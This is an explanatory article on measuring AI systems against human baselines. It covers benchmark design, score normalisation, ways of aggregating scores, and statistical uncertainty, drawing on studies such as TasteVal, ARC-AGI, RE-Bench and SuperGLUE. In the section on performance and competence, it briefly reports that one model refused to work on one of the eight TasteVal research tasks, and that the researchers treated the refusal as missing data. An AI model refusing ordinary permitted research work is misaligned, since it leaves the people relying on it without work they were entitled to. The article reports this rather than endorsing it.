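*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) uses this kind of baseline. It is designed to measure what it calls experimental research taste, which is how well an AI chooses experiments and draws conclusions from them. Its eight tasks come from AI research, and include choosing training data for a language model. The AI or person under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate AI system, the Coder, writes the code, runs it and reports the result. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had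 recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became its baseline.

The main result is a "compute multiplier", which is the time the expert baseline needed on a GPU, a chip used to train AI models, divided by the GPU time the AI needed to reach the same score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it matched the baseline's score in less than half the GPU time. Its final scores were better by a smaller margin, averaging 1.14 on a scale where a deliberately naive solution scores 0 and the expert baseline scores 1. Three other models had multipliers above 1 in the standard set-up, but their confidence intervals included values below 1.

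The comparison favours the people in one respect, because the AI's result on each task is an average over six runs, while the human result is the best of at least two. A multiplier above 1 is therefore stronger evidence than it would be against the average expert. But there are only eight tasks, and the multipliers vary so much between them that the choice of tasks accounts for most of the uncertainty.

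Whether this baseline is too strict depends on the decision being made. A laboratory that can give each problem to its most suitable researcher should compare the AI with that researcher. A small company that can hire only one person should compare the AI with one person's results across all the tasks, because a best-of-panel score would understate the AI's usefulness to the company.

### Instructions, practice and tools

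The people and the AI also need comparable conditions, though these often can't be identical, even in how the question is presented. The people in LeGris and colleagues' study saw coloured grids and painted their answers with a mouse. One AI system on the public leaderboard at the time, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, received the grids as lists of numbers and answered with lists. A person given those lists would probably do much worse, so using the same format for both would not make the comparison fairer.

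Practice also affects how well people perform. LeGris and colleagues gave their participants a tutorial puzzle and a quiz on the instructions. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review before seeing the task. Even so, the experts seem to have needed time to learn the format. An automatic monitor rejected an average of 5.6 experiment descriptions per baseline run, compared with 0.5 for Opus 5.5, mostly because they left out details that the Coder needed. The experts' rejection rate was 69% lower in the last ten GPU hours than in the first ten. Rejections used no GPU time, so they distort the comparison less than they otherwise would, but people who are still learning how to phrase a request are not yet showing how well they can design an experiment.

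The tools people are given can change what a human baseline measures. Jaffe and Sherburn barred the experts from using AI to design experiments or interpret results, but let them use the same AI Coder as the models. Their baseline therefore measures how well a researcher performs with an AI programmer. This suits a test of judgement, but provides little evidence of how fast researchers work unaided.

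### Attempts, pay and time

Extra attempts helped the crowdworkers on ARC-AGI-1 a great deal.

| Attempts allowed | Average human score |
|---|---|
| One | 47.8% |
| Two | 60.2% |
| Three | 64.2% |

The one-attempt and two-attempt scores come from the same people and the same puzzles. An AI score of 55% would be above the average human score for one attempt but below the average for two. Participants were also told after each attempt whether it was correct, which is useful for the next one.

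It isn't obvious what counts as one attempt by an AI. A system based on GPT-4o, which LeGris and colleagues used for comparison, generated about 8,000 programs for a puzzle and chose which answers to submit by majority vote. Under the rules, it made only a few attempts. People also consider and reject ideas before submitting, but not thousands of them, so counting submissions treats the two only superficially alike.

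Pay affects both how hard people try and what they try to do. LeGris and colleagues paid participants $10, plus a $1 bonus that depended on one randomly chosen puzzle, and set no time limit, so participants had little money at stake but no reason to hurry. The ARC-AGI-2 panel earned more and had a reason to skip difficult puzzles. Neither arrangement measures what people can do with both plenty of time and a strong reason to solve every puzzle.

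Researchers can also match AI and humans by cost instead of time, which often gives a different result. The o3 preview scored 76% and 88% on ARC-AGI-1 at an estimated $200 and $20,000 per puzzle, while eWeek gives $17 per puzzle for the human panel on ARC-AGI-2. In *TasteVal*, the AI cost less, averaging $282 per run with Opus 5.5, compared with $9,123 with an expert, including salary. With the expert's budget, the AI could make many more runs and submit the best.

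### How a time limit can reverse the result

RE-Bench, a benchmark that Wijk, Lin and colleagues published in 2024, became the standard example of how much time limits matter. AI agents and human experts worked on seven open-ended engineering problems from machine-learning research, and the experts had eight hours per attempt. The best agents scored higher when both sides had two hours. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours, and clearly ahead with a total of 32 hours spread over several attempts. The agents worked quickly but gained less from additional time. Reporting only the two-hour or only the 32-hour result would therefore have misled readers.

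Those agents used models from 2024, and newer results don't show the same reversal. Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated their scores as if each run had ended early, at budgets from 5 to 40 GPU hours. Opus 5.5's multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 from 10 hours onwards. They found no clear evidence that a longer budget would put the experts ahead. The experts worked on these tasks for a median of 67 hours. Newer models also keep improving their work for longer. With Claude Fable 5.1, 43% of runs improved after the first 30 GPU hours, compared with 21% of runs with GPT-5, a model from 2025.

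In *TasteVal*, however, the Coder writes the code for everyone, whereas the experts and agents in RE-Bench wrote their own. Jaffe and Sherburn tested whether this mattered for one model, Claude Opus 4.8, by letting it do the whole job, including the coding. Its multiplier was 0.80, statistically indistinguishable from the 0.84 it had with the separate Coder. No expert attempted the whole job, so we can't tell from this check how people would have compared.

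The tasks also provide quick and reliable feedback, which most research lacks. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made a version that hid the scoring rule and the scores. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although the drop was not statistically significant with so few tasks. The experts did not attempt this version, so the 0.54 compares an AI without feedback to people who had it. Finding out whether experts would lose more or less than the AI without feedback would require testing them under the same conditions.

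### "Superhuman" scores on language tests

The tests behind early claims that AI understood language better than people often compared the two under different conditions. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues, 2023) examined two well-known English benchmarks for natural language understanding (NLU): SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks, and SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. The best systems outscored the human baseline on six of the ten SuperGLUE tasks and on both versions of SQuAD.

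On seven of the SuperGLUE tasks, people answered only part of the test, while the AI systems answered all of it. The smallest share was in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where people answered 100 of the 3,245 questions (3%) and scored 89.0%. The best system in Declerck and colleagues' table scored 92.4%. A score of 89% on 100 randomly chosen questions has a 95% margin of error of about six points, so the system's 3.4-point lead could be due to the choice of questions.

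"Human performance" on a leaderboard could also mean different baselines for different tasks. Crowdworkers earned an average of $3.60 an hour on one SuperGLUE task and $23.75 on six others, and nobody disclosed the pay for another. For the six better-paid tasks, the benchmark's creators used only workers who did at least as well as the median worker in a practice round, then took a majority vote of five. That probably made the baseline higher than a typical crowdworker's score. The baseline for SQuAD's first version came from scoring one arbitrary person's answers against those of other people, which probably made it too low.

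The answer key was sometimes wrong. One BoolQ question is whether a player can be substituted twice in football. The dataset's answer is yes, but the accompanying passage is about how many substitutions a team may make. In another task, the dataset marks "Mass of the object" as correct and "The object's mass" as incorrect for the same question. Careful people lose marks on such items, but an AI system trained on similar examples can gain them by learning the patterns in the key.

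Declerck and colleagues gave 25 people at a language technology conference in Copenhagen six items from one of the tasks, which is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two phrases. The dataset labels "fall" as having the same meaning in "Fall asleep" and "She fell to pieces after she lost her work", but 17 of the 24 people who answered disagreed. The majority answer differed from the dataset's label on three of the six items. All three are also on the researchers' own list of doubtful items, so the experiment confirms that these items are debatable but can't show how common such items are.

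Declerck and colleagues cite an earlier study that provides better evidence. In it, Nangia and Bowman looked only at items from GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, on which five people all agreed. The gap between people and systems widened by more than three points on average, and on some tasks the systems scored lower on these clear items than on the full test. This would be expected if the systems had learned quirks of the dataset that help on unclear or mislabelled items.

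Declerck and colleagues conclude that the scores gave no real evidence of superhuman ability, and say they can't claim the opposite either. They examined specialised models that are now several years old, so this conclusion doesn't extend to current AI. But their criticisms of the human baselines apply to any AI compared with those baselines.

### Performance and competence

Many of these problems involve the distinction between performance and competence, which the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied to AI in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons* (2020). Performance is what someone does on a particular test, while competence is the underlying knowledge or ability, which the test may fail to reveal. For example, a person with a sore throat will sing a song badly even if they know it well. Firestone argues that researchers should be careful before treating a difference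 between human and machine scores as a difference in ability. He recommends giving the machine human-like limits, giving people machine-like limits, or adapting the test so that it reveals each side's abilities.

The ARC puzzles show how human performance can fall short of competence. Someone who has worked out the rule but miscolours a single cell fails the attempt. The rise from 47.8% to 60.2% with a second attempt probably comes partly from people correcting such slips, although part must come from people trying a different rule. LeGris and colleagues also asked participants to describe the rule in words, so their understanding can be checked without relying on the finished grid.

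An AI can also perform below its competence. Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of the eight *TasteVal* tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusal as missing data because they wanted to know how well the model designs experiments. A company that needed the task done would count it as a failure. The decision made little difference, since the multiplier was 2.25 instead of 2.30 when Jaffe and Sherburn scored every model and the experts on only the other seven tasks.

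A system can also score well on a test without having the competence the test is meant to measure. Declerck and colleagues describe tests in which a system reads a premise and decides whether a second sentence follows from it. BERT, a language model from 2018, seemed to do this almost as well as people. When other researchers built examples in which the usual word patterns pointed to the wrong answer, its accuracy fell to chance or below. On some datasets, models did surprisingly well without seeing the premise, because the crowdworkers who wrote the false sentences had often used words such as "not". On a test of factual questions, a model called BART answered 76% correctly when the questions had appeared in its training data, but less than 2% when neither the question nor the answer had.

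The distinction between competence and performance can be abused, because anyone who dislikes a result can say that the losing side was competent but performed badly. That explanation is useful only if it leads to a prediction researchers can check, for example that people will do better on a second attempt, or that an AI will do worse once the misleading word patterns are removed.

### What developers should report

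Readers can judge these issues only if they know how the people were tested. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists what a developer should disclose when it publishes the results of a dangerous-capability test, with a minimum requirement for each item and a higher one for full credit. The minimum includes the number of people, their qualifications, a summary of their scores, the time they were allowed, and the resources they had, such as internet access. For full credit, the developer must also report the statistical uncertainty of the human scores, how it motivated people to do well, how long they spent on a typical question, and any sign that they were not trying. All of this has to be in the developer's own report, even if another organisation tested the people.

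Tired or badly paid participants weaken the human baseline. This makes an AI look more impressive on a commercial benchmark, but more dangerous than it is in a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* allows developers to omit a human baseline if they explain why. Testing people may be illegal, unsafe or too expensive, or it may be pointless because earlier models already scored far above experts. The developer must then offer another point of comparison, such as a threshold agreed by a panel of specialists or, for a less advanced model, the score of a more capable one. The standard warns that if developers compare models only with each other, each new model may look like a small step from the last while the absolute level of capability becomes concerning.

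## How are scores on different tasks combined into one figure?

Researchers put the scores for each task on a common scale before combining them into one figure. A perfect score in the Atari version of Pong is 21, while programs have scored more than 600,000 in James Bond, so an average of the raw scores would depend almost entirely on James Bond. The choice of scale and of summary statistic can each change which system looks better.

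### The human-normalised score

Write $a_j$ for the AI's score on task $j$, $r_j$ for the score of random play and $h_j$ for the human baseline. The human-normalised score is

$$z_j = \frac{a_j - r_j}{h_j - r_j}.$$

Random play gets 0%, the human baseline gets 100%, and an AI halfway between them gets 50%. Unlike a plain ratio, the formula also works when lower scores are better. If random guessing produces 40 errors, a person makes 10 and the AI makes 16, the AI's score is $(16-40)/(10-40)$, or 80%.

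The problem comes from the denominator, which is the reference player's margin over random play. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists widely used reference scores for Atari games. In Pong, random play scores −20.7 and the human 14.6, so a perfect 21 counts as 118%. In Boxing, random play scores 0.1 and the human 12.1, so a perfect 100 counts as 832.5%. Both scores are perfect, but the Boxing score counts about seven times as much because the reference player was much further from a perfect score there.

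When the two reference scores are close, small errors in measuring them also change the percentage a lot. If the reference player had scored six points fewer in Boxing, the same perfect game would count as 1,665%. Double Dunk, a basketball game, is even more sensitive. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (Fan, 2021) lists a score of 22 as 1,845% and a score of 24 as 1,936%. Two points therefore add 91 percentage points, so the human and random scores must be only 2.2 points apart.

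Games with no practical limit on the score can produce very large percentages even when the gap between the reference scores is wider. The reference scores for James Bond are 29.0 and 302.8, and one program in Fan's tables scored 620,780, or about 227,000%. The program's mean over 57 games was 9,621%, and James Bond alone contributed almost 4,000 percentage points of that.

The scale runs backwards if the person does worse than random play. This can happen with real players. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012), in *The Arcade Learning Environment*, introduced Atari games as a general test for AI and asked a beginner to play a few of them. In Boxing the beginner averaged −2 and random play −1. Their best learning program scored 44, which the formula would turn into −4,500%, while another program's −3, worse than both references, would become 200%. (They did not use the beginner's scores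 this way, and said that they weren't trying to provide an accurate human benchmark.)

Even when the formula works properly, the meaning of 100% depends on how well the reference player plays. One of their programs scored 665 in Seaquest, where the beginner scored 156 and random play scored 108, so the formula puts the program at 1,160% of the beginner's level. With the reference scores in the 2026 list, 42,054.7 for the human and 68.4 for random play, the same 665 would be 1.4%. The two random scores differ, so the test conditions probably did too, but that can't explain much of the gap between the percentages.

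One can avoid human references altogether. Bellemare and colleagues tried three other scales:

- Dividing by the random score alone turned scores of 10 to 20 in Freeway into thousands, because random play scores almost nothing there.
- Using the range of scores from 37 very simple strategies, such as repeating one action throughout, made most games comparable.
- Using the range from the worst to the best program under test kept every score between 0 and 1. But the best program got a 1 in Venture even though it played nowhere near as well as a person.

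A scale based on the lowest and highest possible scores also prevents extreme results, but, as Fan points out, it no longer shows how the AI compares with people.

### Five scores, several summaries

Suppose an AI has human-normalised scores of 250, 180, 120, 20 and 0 on five tasks, with the median person at 100 on each.

The AI's mean score per task is 114. In a mean, a surplus on one task makes up for a shortfall on another. That is reasonable for money or points, but a score of 250 on the first task doesn't help someone who needs the fifth task done.

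The median is 120, which is the level the AI reaches on at least half of the tasks.

The geometric mean multiplies the $n$ scores together and takes the $n$th root, so doubling one score exactly offsets halving another. It answers the question of what multiple of human performance the AI typically achieves. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so researchers have to replace zeros with something else. Raising the zero to 1 gives

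$$(250 \times 180 \times 120 \times 20 \times 1)^{1/5} \approx 40,$$

and raising it to 0.1 gives about 26. Another remedy is to add 1 to every score, take the geometric mean and subtract 1 at the end. Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet (2025), in *Hadamax Encoding*, use a weighted formula of this kind to estimate a result for 57 Atari games from only three or ten of them. For the five scores here, the unweighted version gives 40%. If we write the scores as 2.5, 1.8, 1.2, 0.2 and 0, however, it gives 0.92, or 92%. The AI's performance is the same in both calculations, and only the units have changed.

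If no scores are zero, the human baseline doesn't affect how two AIs compare under a geometric mean. It can under an arithmetic mean. Suppose random play scores zero on two tasks, one AI scores 10 and 40, and another scores 20 on both. With a human baseline of 10 and 40, the arithmetic means of their normalised scores are 100% and 125%. With a baseline of 20 on both tasks, they are 125% and 100%, which reverses the ranking. The AIs' geometric means are equal with either baseline, because the product of each AI's scores is divided by the same human scores, which cancel out in the comparison. Ying and colleagues use a geometric mean for AI GameStore.

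The interquartile mean measures how well the AI does on the middle half of the scores, leaving out the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. A quarter of five scores isn't a whole number, so one common convention is to drop one score from each end. That leaves 180, 120 and 20, which have a mean of about 107.

The AI beats the median person on three of five tasks, so the share of tasks above the human baseline is 60%, regardless of the margin on each task.

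The win-or-tie rate instead measures how often judges would rate the AI's work at least as good as a particular person's. If the AI faced the median person once on each task, the rate would also be 60%. But suppose its opponents are people chosen at random, and it matches or beats 95%, 90%, 60%, 5% and 0% of them on the five tasks. Its win-or-tie rate is then the average, 50%. An AI can therefore match or beat the median person on most tasks and still lose half of its individual contests.

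The performance curve keeps the whole set of scores. For each threshold $\tau$, it gives the share of tasks on which the AI scores more than $\tau$:

$$F(\tau) = \frac{\text{number of tasks with } z_j > \tau}{n}.$$

For the five scores, the curve starts at 80%, drops to 60% at a threshold of 20, to 40% at 120, to 20% at 180 and to zero at 250. It answers the question of how often the AI reaches whatever standard the reader cares about. Several of the other summaries can be read from it. Its height at 100 is the share of tasks above the human baseline, and the median is where it drops past 50%. The mean is the area under it:

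$$0.8 \times 20 + 0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 70 = 114.$$

Another option is to count every score above 100 as 100 before taking the mean. This gives no credit for exceeding the human baseline, so the result shows how far the AI falls short of it on average. Here the capped mean is 64, a shortfall of 36.

The summaries react very differently when a single score changes.

| Summary | Original scores | The 20 falls to 0 | The 250 rises to 2,500 |
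|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| Mean | 114 | 110 | 564 |
| Geometric mean, zeros raised to 1 | 40 | 22 | 64 |
| Interquartile mean | 107 | 100 | 107 |
| Mean, capped at 100 | 64 | 60 | 64 |
| Share above the human baseline | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Worst score | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The median stays at 120 whether the AI loses its remaining ability on the fourth task or becomes ten times better at the first. But it is very sensitive to the middle score. If that score rose from 120 to 170, the median would rise by 50 points and the mean by only 10. Fan warns that developers could exploit this by adjusting a program's settings to suit the games near its median.

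The choice between mean and median can also reverse a ranking. The program with the very high James Bond score has a median of 1,146%. Another program in Fan's tables has a mean of 4,996%, about half the first program's, but a much higher median of 2,041%. Fan recommends reporting both figures.

### From the median to the interquartile mean

In 2012, Bellemare and colleagues recommended the median because it is generally more robust than the mean to outliers, meaning scores far from the rest. They were comparing five learning programs on 55 games, using a scale where 1 meant matching the best of a set of simple strategies. In a shooting game called Zaxxon, the best simple strategy scored 2 and one of the programs scored 3,365, so the program's scaled score was well over 1,000. This result alone would add at least 20 to its mean over the 55 games. The program looked dramatically better than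 the others on the mean, entirely because of Zaxxon, but not on the median.

Along with proposing the median, they drew performance curves, which they considered a more accurate picture, and counted the games on which one program did significantly better or worse than another. But a single number is easier to put in an abstract than a curve, and the median human-normalised score became a standard headline figure for Atari.

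The median's weakness was clear by the time of *The Reactor* (2017), a paper on a game-playing program. Programs of the time scored well below the human baseline on Montezuma's Revenge, a hard game. Scoring 2,500 there instead of zero did not raise a program's median, because both results were in the lower half of its scores. The mean was no better, because about ten high-scoring games could explain more than half of the variation between programs. The paper added average ranks and Elo ratings, which are used in chess to rate players by whom they beat.

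In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) argued for replacing the median with the interquartile mean. They objected to the same insensitivity to low scores. They also objected that the median's value depends on the scores of at most two tasks, so it wastes most of the data and varies a lot when researchers can do only a few training runs. The interquartile mean uses the middle half of the results, which makes it steadier.

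The interquartile mean also avoids most of the bias that the median has when it is calculated from few runs. In one test, several programs were each trained 100 times on 26 Atari games, and smaller sets of runs were drawn from the results. For one program, the median expected from three runs differed from that expected from 100 runs by 0.05, on a scale where the human baseline is 1. The interquartile mean differed by only 0.006.

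Agarwal and colleagues leave out individual runs rather than whole tasks. With 26 games and ten runs on each, they sort all 260 scores together, drop the lowest 65 and the highest 65, and average the remaining 130. The average can therefore include some of a program's runs on a game but not others.

The interquartile mean is still a poor guide to an AI's worst tasks. In the five-task example, it would be 107 whether the AI scored 0 or 15 on the last task. It can hide complete failure on nearly a quarter of the tasks, which might be the most important result for a claim about general capability. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting performance curves and the average shortfall from the human baseline alongside it. When they re-examined well-known programs on 55 games, newer programs usually did better by the median and the interquartile mean but seemed to do worse on games where they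 were below human level.

As Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, the median is more robust to outliers than the interquartile mean. If three games in ten had extremely high scores like the one in James Bond, removing the top quarter of scores would still leave some of them in the average, but their size would not affect the median.

The median also shows whether the AI beats the human baseline on most tasks, while the interquartile mean can be misleading on this point. Suppose the baseline is 100 and an AI scores 20, 90, 90, 150 and 300. The middle three scores average 110, so the interquartile mean is above the baseline, but the AI beat the baseline on only two of the five tasks. The median is 90, which correctly falls below the baseline.

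A third advantage of the median is that, with an odd number of tasks, a small denominator can't move it from one side of 100% to the other, as can easily happen to a mean. This holds as long as the person beats random play on every task, because $z_j$ is then above 100% exactly when the AI outscores the person, however close the two reference scores are. A small denominator can still exaggerate the size of the median. I would still report the median (or the share of tasks won) next to the interquartile mean for anyone who only wants to know which side of the human baseline an AI is on.

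Researchers haven't settled on one way to combine scores. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends the interquartile mean and performance curves, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) uses the interquartile mean. Kooi and colleagues focus on the median over 57 games, which they call best practice in the field, and include a performance curve.

### A median of 95.5% and a mean of 85.7%

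*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) shows how much the choice can matter outside games. The study used 36 prediction tasks from articles in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals, including predicting how well compounds dissolve and which parts of a protein bind to other molecules. Each article had presented a new deep-learning method, meaning one based on many-layered neural networks. The study tested how much of that method's advantage Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 could reproduce by writing one ordinary program that ran for at most 30 minutes without specialised chips.

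Claude's scores were calculated with the human-normalised formula, but with different reference points. Zero is the score of a trivial predictor, such as one that always guesses the average, and 100% is the published method's score. Claude made five attempts at each task, and the task's result was the median of the attempts that produced a score. Across the 36 tasks, the median result was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. Six tasks had results below 50%, which lowered the mean but did not affect the median.

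Of the 180 attempts, 23 produced nothing that could be scored, and the main figures leave them out. Counting them as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% and leaves the median at 95.5%. On three tasks, at most two of the five attempts could be scored, so the median score on each becomes zero. Ignoring the failures may be reasonable for someone who can rerun a failed attempt, but not for someone who has to take the first result.

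Claude matched or beat the published method on 12 of the 36 tasks and fell short on the other two-thirds. This makes its performance look weaker than either average does. The median could still be 95.5% because many of the shortfalls were small on the normalised scale.

A small difference on that scale can still matter in practice. For one task, predicting molecular energies, the trivial predictor's average error was 7.74 and the published method's was 0.11. A program with an error of 0.5 would score 95%, although its error would be more than four times that of the published method. The denominator is so large here that a difference a chemist might care about barely changes the score, which is the opposite of the problem in Boxing. Ellington and colleagues caution that equal steps on their scale need not be equally useful.

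The 100% mark in this study is also a published method's reported score, not the performance of people tested on the same task. Most of the task descriptions given to Claude included that score. The 95.5% is therefore evidence of how much a complicated method adds over a simple one, but it doesn't show where Claude would rank among people given the same data and half an hour of computing time.

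## How much could the result change with other tasks, people or runs?

Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, compared AI models with people on detective stories. Five computer science students in London read the clues in eleven cases and answered 37 questions about them, and so did 22 models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 1.45 on a scale from 0 to 3, just above the human average of 1.43. Assuming that human scores follow a bell curve, this puts GPT-4.1 at the 53rd percentile of people. But the 95% interval around that figure runs from 0 to 91, so the model could be worse than nearly everyone or better than nine people in ten. (A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples.)

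The result could have been different with other questions, other people, or another run of the same model. Leelawat and Griffin ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 five times each and estimated how much each source of error contributes.

| What varies | GPT-4.1's percentile | GPT-5's percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 53 | 98 |
| People only | 1 to 82 | 93 to 100 |
| Questions only | 34 to 71 | 90 to 100 |
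| Runs only | 45 to 61 | 96 to 98 |
| All three | 0 to 91 | 86 to 100 |

The paper describes the errors from people and questions as roughly equal. That fits GPT-5, but for GPT-4.1 the small number of people adds far more error than the questions do. GPT-5 outscored all five students, so its position depends less on which students took part and more on the assumption that scores follow a bell curve, since five people can't show directly what the top 2% would score.

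### More runs can't replace more tasks

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger population. Write $x_i$ for the AI's average score on question $i$ over endless runs, and $\sigma_i^2$ for the variance of its score on that question from one run to the next. With $n$ questions and $K$ runs of each, the variance of the AI's mean score is

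$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over questions. The square root of this variance is the standard error, which is the typical size of the error. Extra runs shrink only the part that is divided by $K$, while extra questions shrink everything.

Suppose every answer is right or wrong, and the AI's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ is then 1/12, and the average run-to-run variance is 1/6. One run on 100 questions has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Averaging four runs on the same questions reduces it to 3.5, and more runs can't reduce it below 2.9. One run on 400 questions has a standard error of 2.5 and takes the same number of answers as the four runs.

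Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the extreme example of two models that never change their answers. On 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test will always give the same scores, but another 100 questions could easily reverse the order, because each model's score typically varies by about five from one set of questions to another. Rerunning the test is enough only if no other questions matter, as with a driving theory exam whose questions are all published.

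People can't repeat a task afresh as a model can, because they remember it. If each person attempts a task once, a study can't separate luck on the day from lasting differences between people.

### A win-or-tie rate of 84.9% on 220 tasks

The public part of *GDPval* has 220 tasks, and on each one judges compare an AI's work with a professional's. Suppose an AI wins or ties 84.9% of the comparisons. If the tasks are an independent random sample, the standard error is at most

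$$\sqrt{\frac{0.849 \times 0.151}{220}} \approx 0.024.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is ±4.7 points, so it runs from 80.2% to 89.6%.

The error is "at most" this large because the formula treats each task as an outright win or loss for the AI. *GDPval* averages nine comparisons per task (three graders for each of three AI attempts), so a task's score can be a fraction such as 7/9. These fractions vary less than zeros and ones with the same mean.

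However, the tasks are not an independent random sample, because five come from each of 44 occupations. If an AI is good at accounting, it will probably do well on all five accounting tasks, so the fifth adds little to what the first four have already shown. Survey statisticians multiply the variance by a "design effect",

$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $m$ is the number of tasks in each group and $\rho$ is the correlation between the scores of two tasks from the same group. If $\rho$ were 0.25, five tasks per occupation would double the variance. The 220 tasks would then be worth 110 independent ones, and the interval would widen to ±6.7 points. If $\rho$ were 1, they would be worth 44, and the interval would be ±10.6.

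A claim about professional work in general needs a wider interval than a claim about only these 44 occupations, because other occupations could have given a different result. For the narrower claim, differences between occupations add no error, because the sample includes all 44 equally. Even the wider interval is a rough guide, because OpenAI did not choose the occupations at random.

Measured correlations between results on related problems vary widely. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school problem from a template. The score typically varied by 2.7 points between draws when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten. The correlation between results on problems from the same template was 0.74, so using ten versions per template instead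 of five, with the same number of templates, would reduce the error by only about 2%.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the correlation was typically only about 0.04. Still, 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 drawn from the whole benchmark. Miller found a similar range in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. Allowing for the grouping made the standard error three times as large on DROP but only 10% larger on RACE-H. Tripling the standard error has the same effect as using a ninth as many independent questions.

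### How well do ten people determine a median?

The human score has its own error. In the AI GameStore study, Ying and colleagues had 106 people each play ten of the 100 games, so about ten people played each game. They used the median score of those players to represent the median human.

A person chosen at random is equally likely to be above or below the population median, if we ignore ties. Ten people are therefore like ten coin tosses, with 1,024 equally likely patterns. The population median is below the second-lowest score only if at most one of the ten people is below the median. That happens in 11 patterns: one in which nobody is below it, and ten in which exactly one person is. The same is true at the top, so the interval from the second-lowest to the second-highest score contains the population median with a probability of

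$$1 - \frac{2 \times 11}{1{,}024} \approx 0.98.$$

This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but the interval is wide, running on average from the 18th to the 82nd percentile of the population. If the ten scores are 12, 25, 31, 38, 46, 54, 63, 71, 90 and 140, their median is 50 and the interval runs from 25 to 90. An AI that scores 60 appears to be 20% above the median person, but the true ratio of its score to the population median could plausibly be anywhere from 0.67 to 2.4. With 100 people, the interval from the 40th-lowest to the 40th-highest score would contain the population median about 96% of the time and would cover roughly the middle fifth of people.

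If different people attempt each task, these errors partly cancel when a study combines many tasks. But if the same ten people attempt every task, an unusually strong group raises the human baseline on all of them, and adding tasks can't correct for that. The five students in the detective study contribute so much of the error because they answered all 37 questions.

### The bootstrap, step by step

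No simple formula gives the error of $R$, the median across tasks of the AI's score divided by the median person's. Researchers can estimate it with the bootstrap, which treats the sample as if it were the whole population and draws new samples from it:

1. Draw as many tasks as the study has, at random and with replacement, so that some tasks appear twice and others not at all. If tasks share a source, draw whole sources instead.
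2. Separately, draw as many people as took part, also with replacement. Anyone drawn twice counts twice on every task they attempted.
3. For each task, draw from the AI's runs in the same way.
4. Recalculate the median person's score on each drawn task, then the ratios, then $R$.
5. Repeat this 10,000 times, sort the results, and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

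In the first section's example of three people and three tasks, the AI scores 60 on every task and $R$ is 1.2. One redraw might pick task 1 twice and task 3 once, and Person A twice and Person C once. The human scores on task 1 would then be 90, 90 and 50, so the ratio would be 60/90, or 0.67. On task 3 they would be 10, 10 and 90, so the ratio would be 60/10, or 6. Because task 1 was picked twice, the three ratios would be 0.67, 0.67 and 6, and $R$ would fall to their median of 0.67, changing the AI's 20% lead into a 33% deficit.

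Drawing all of a person's scores together matters because someone who is strong on one task is often strong on others. If the bootstrap drew individual scores instead, it would treat ten answers from one person as answers from ten people. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026) uses the better method and draws participants and scenes independently. According to *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), statisticians have proved that no resampling method gives exactly the correct variance when both people and items vary, but drawing them separately usually makes the interval only slightly too wide.

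The bootstrap can't make up for having very few people or sources. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of reasoning about beliefs, had three human evaluations, so it resamples only the stories behind its questions and warns that its intervals don't cover variation among people in general. When Qiu resampled software projects in a test that contained two of them, his 95% intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time. Estimating the correlation from earlier systems' results on the same benchmark worked better, and even three earlier systems were enough to plan the test of a typical new one.

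Whether a result counts as significant can depend on what the bootstrap resamples. In *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026), one data-analysis system beat another by 24 points on 80 tasks. Resampling individual tasks gave an interval that excluded zero, but resampling the ten families that the tasks came from gave an interval from −13 to +56. Ten families are too few for a reliable interval, according to the paper, so the second interval serves more as a reason to doubt the lead than as a measure of its uncertainty.

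### Why both sides should attempt the same tasks

If an AI and a group of people attempt different tasks, one side may get the easier ones. On the same tasks, difficulty affects both sides and partly cancels out. If $a$ is the AI's score on a task and $h$ the human score, the variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(a-h) = \operatorname{Var}(a) + \operatorname{Var}(h) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(a,h).$$

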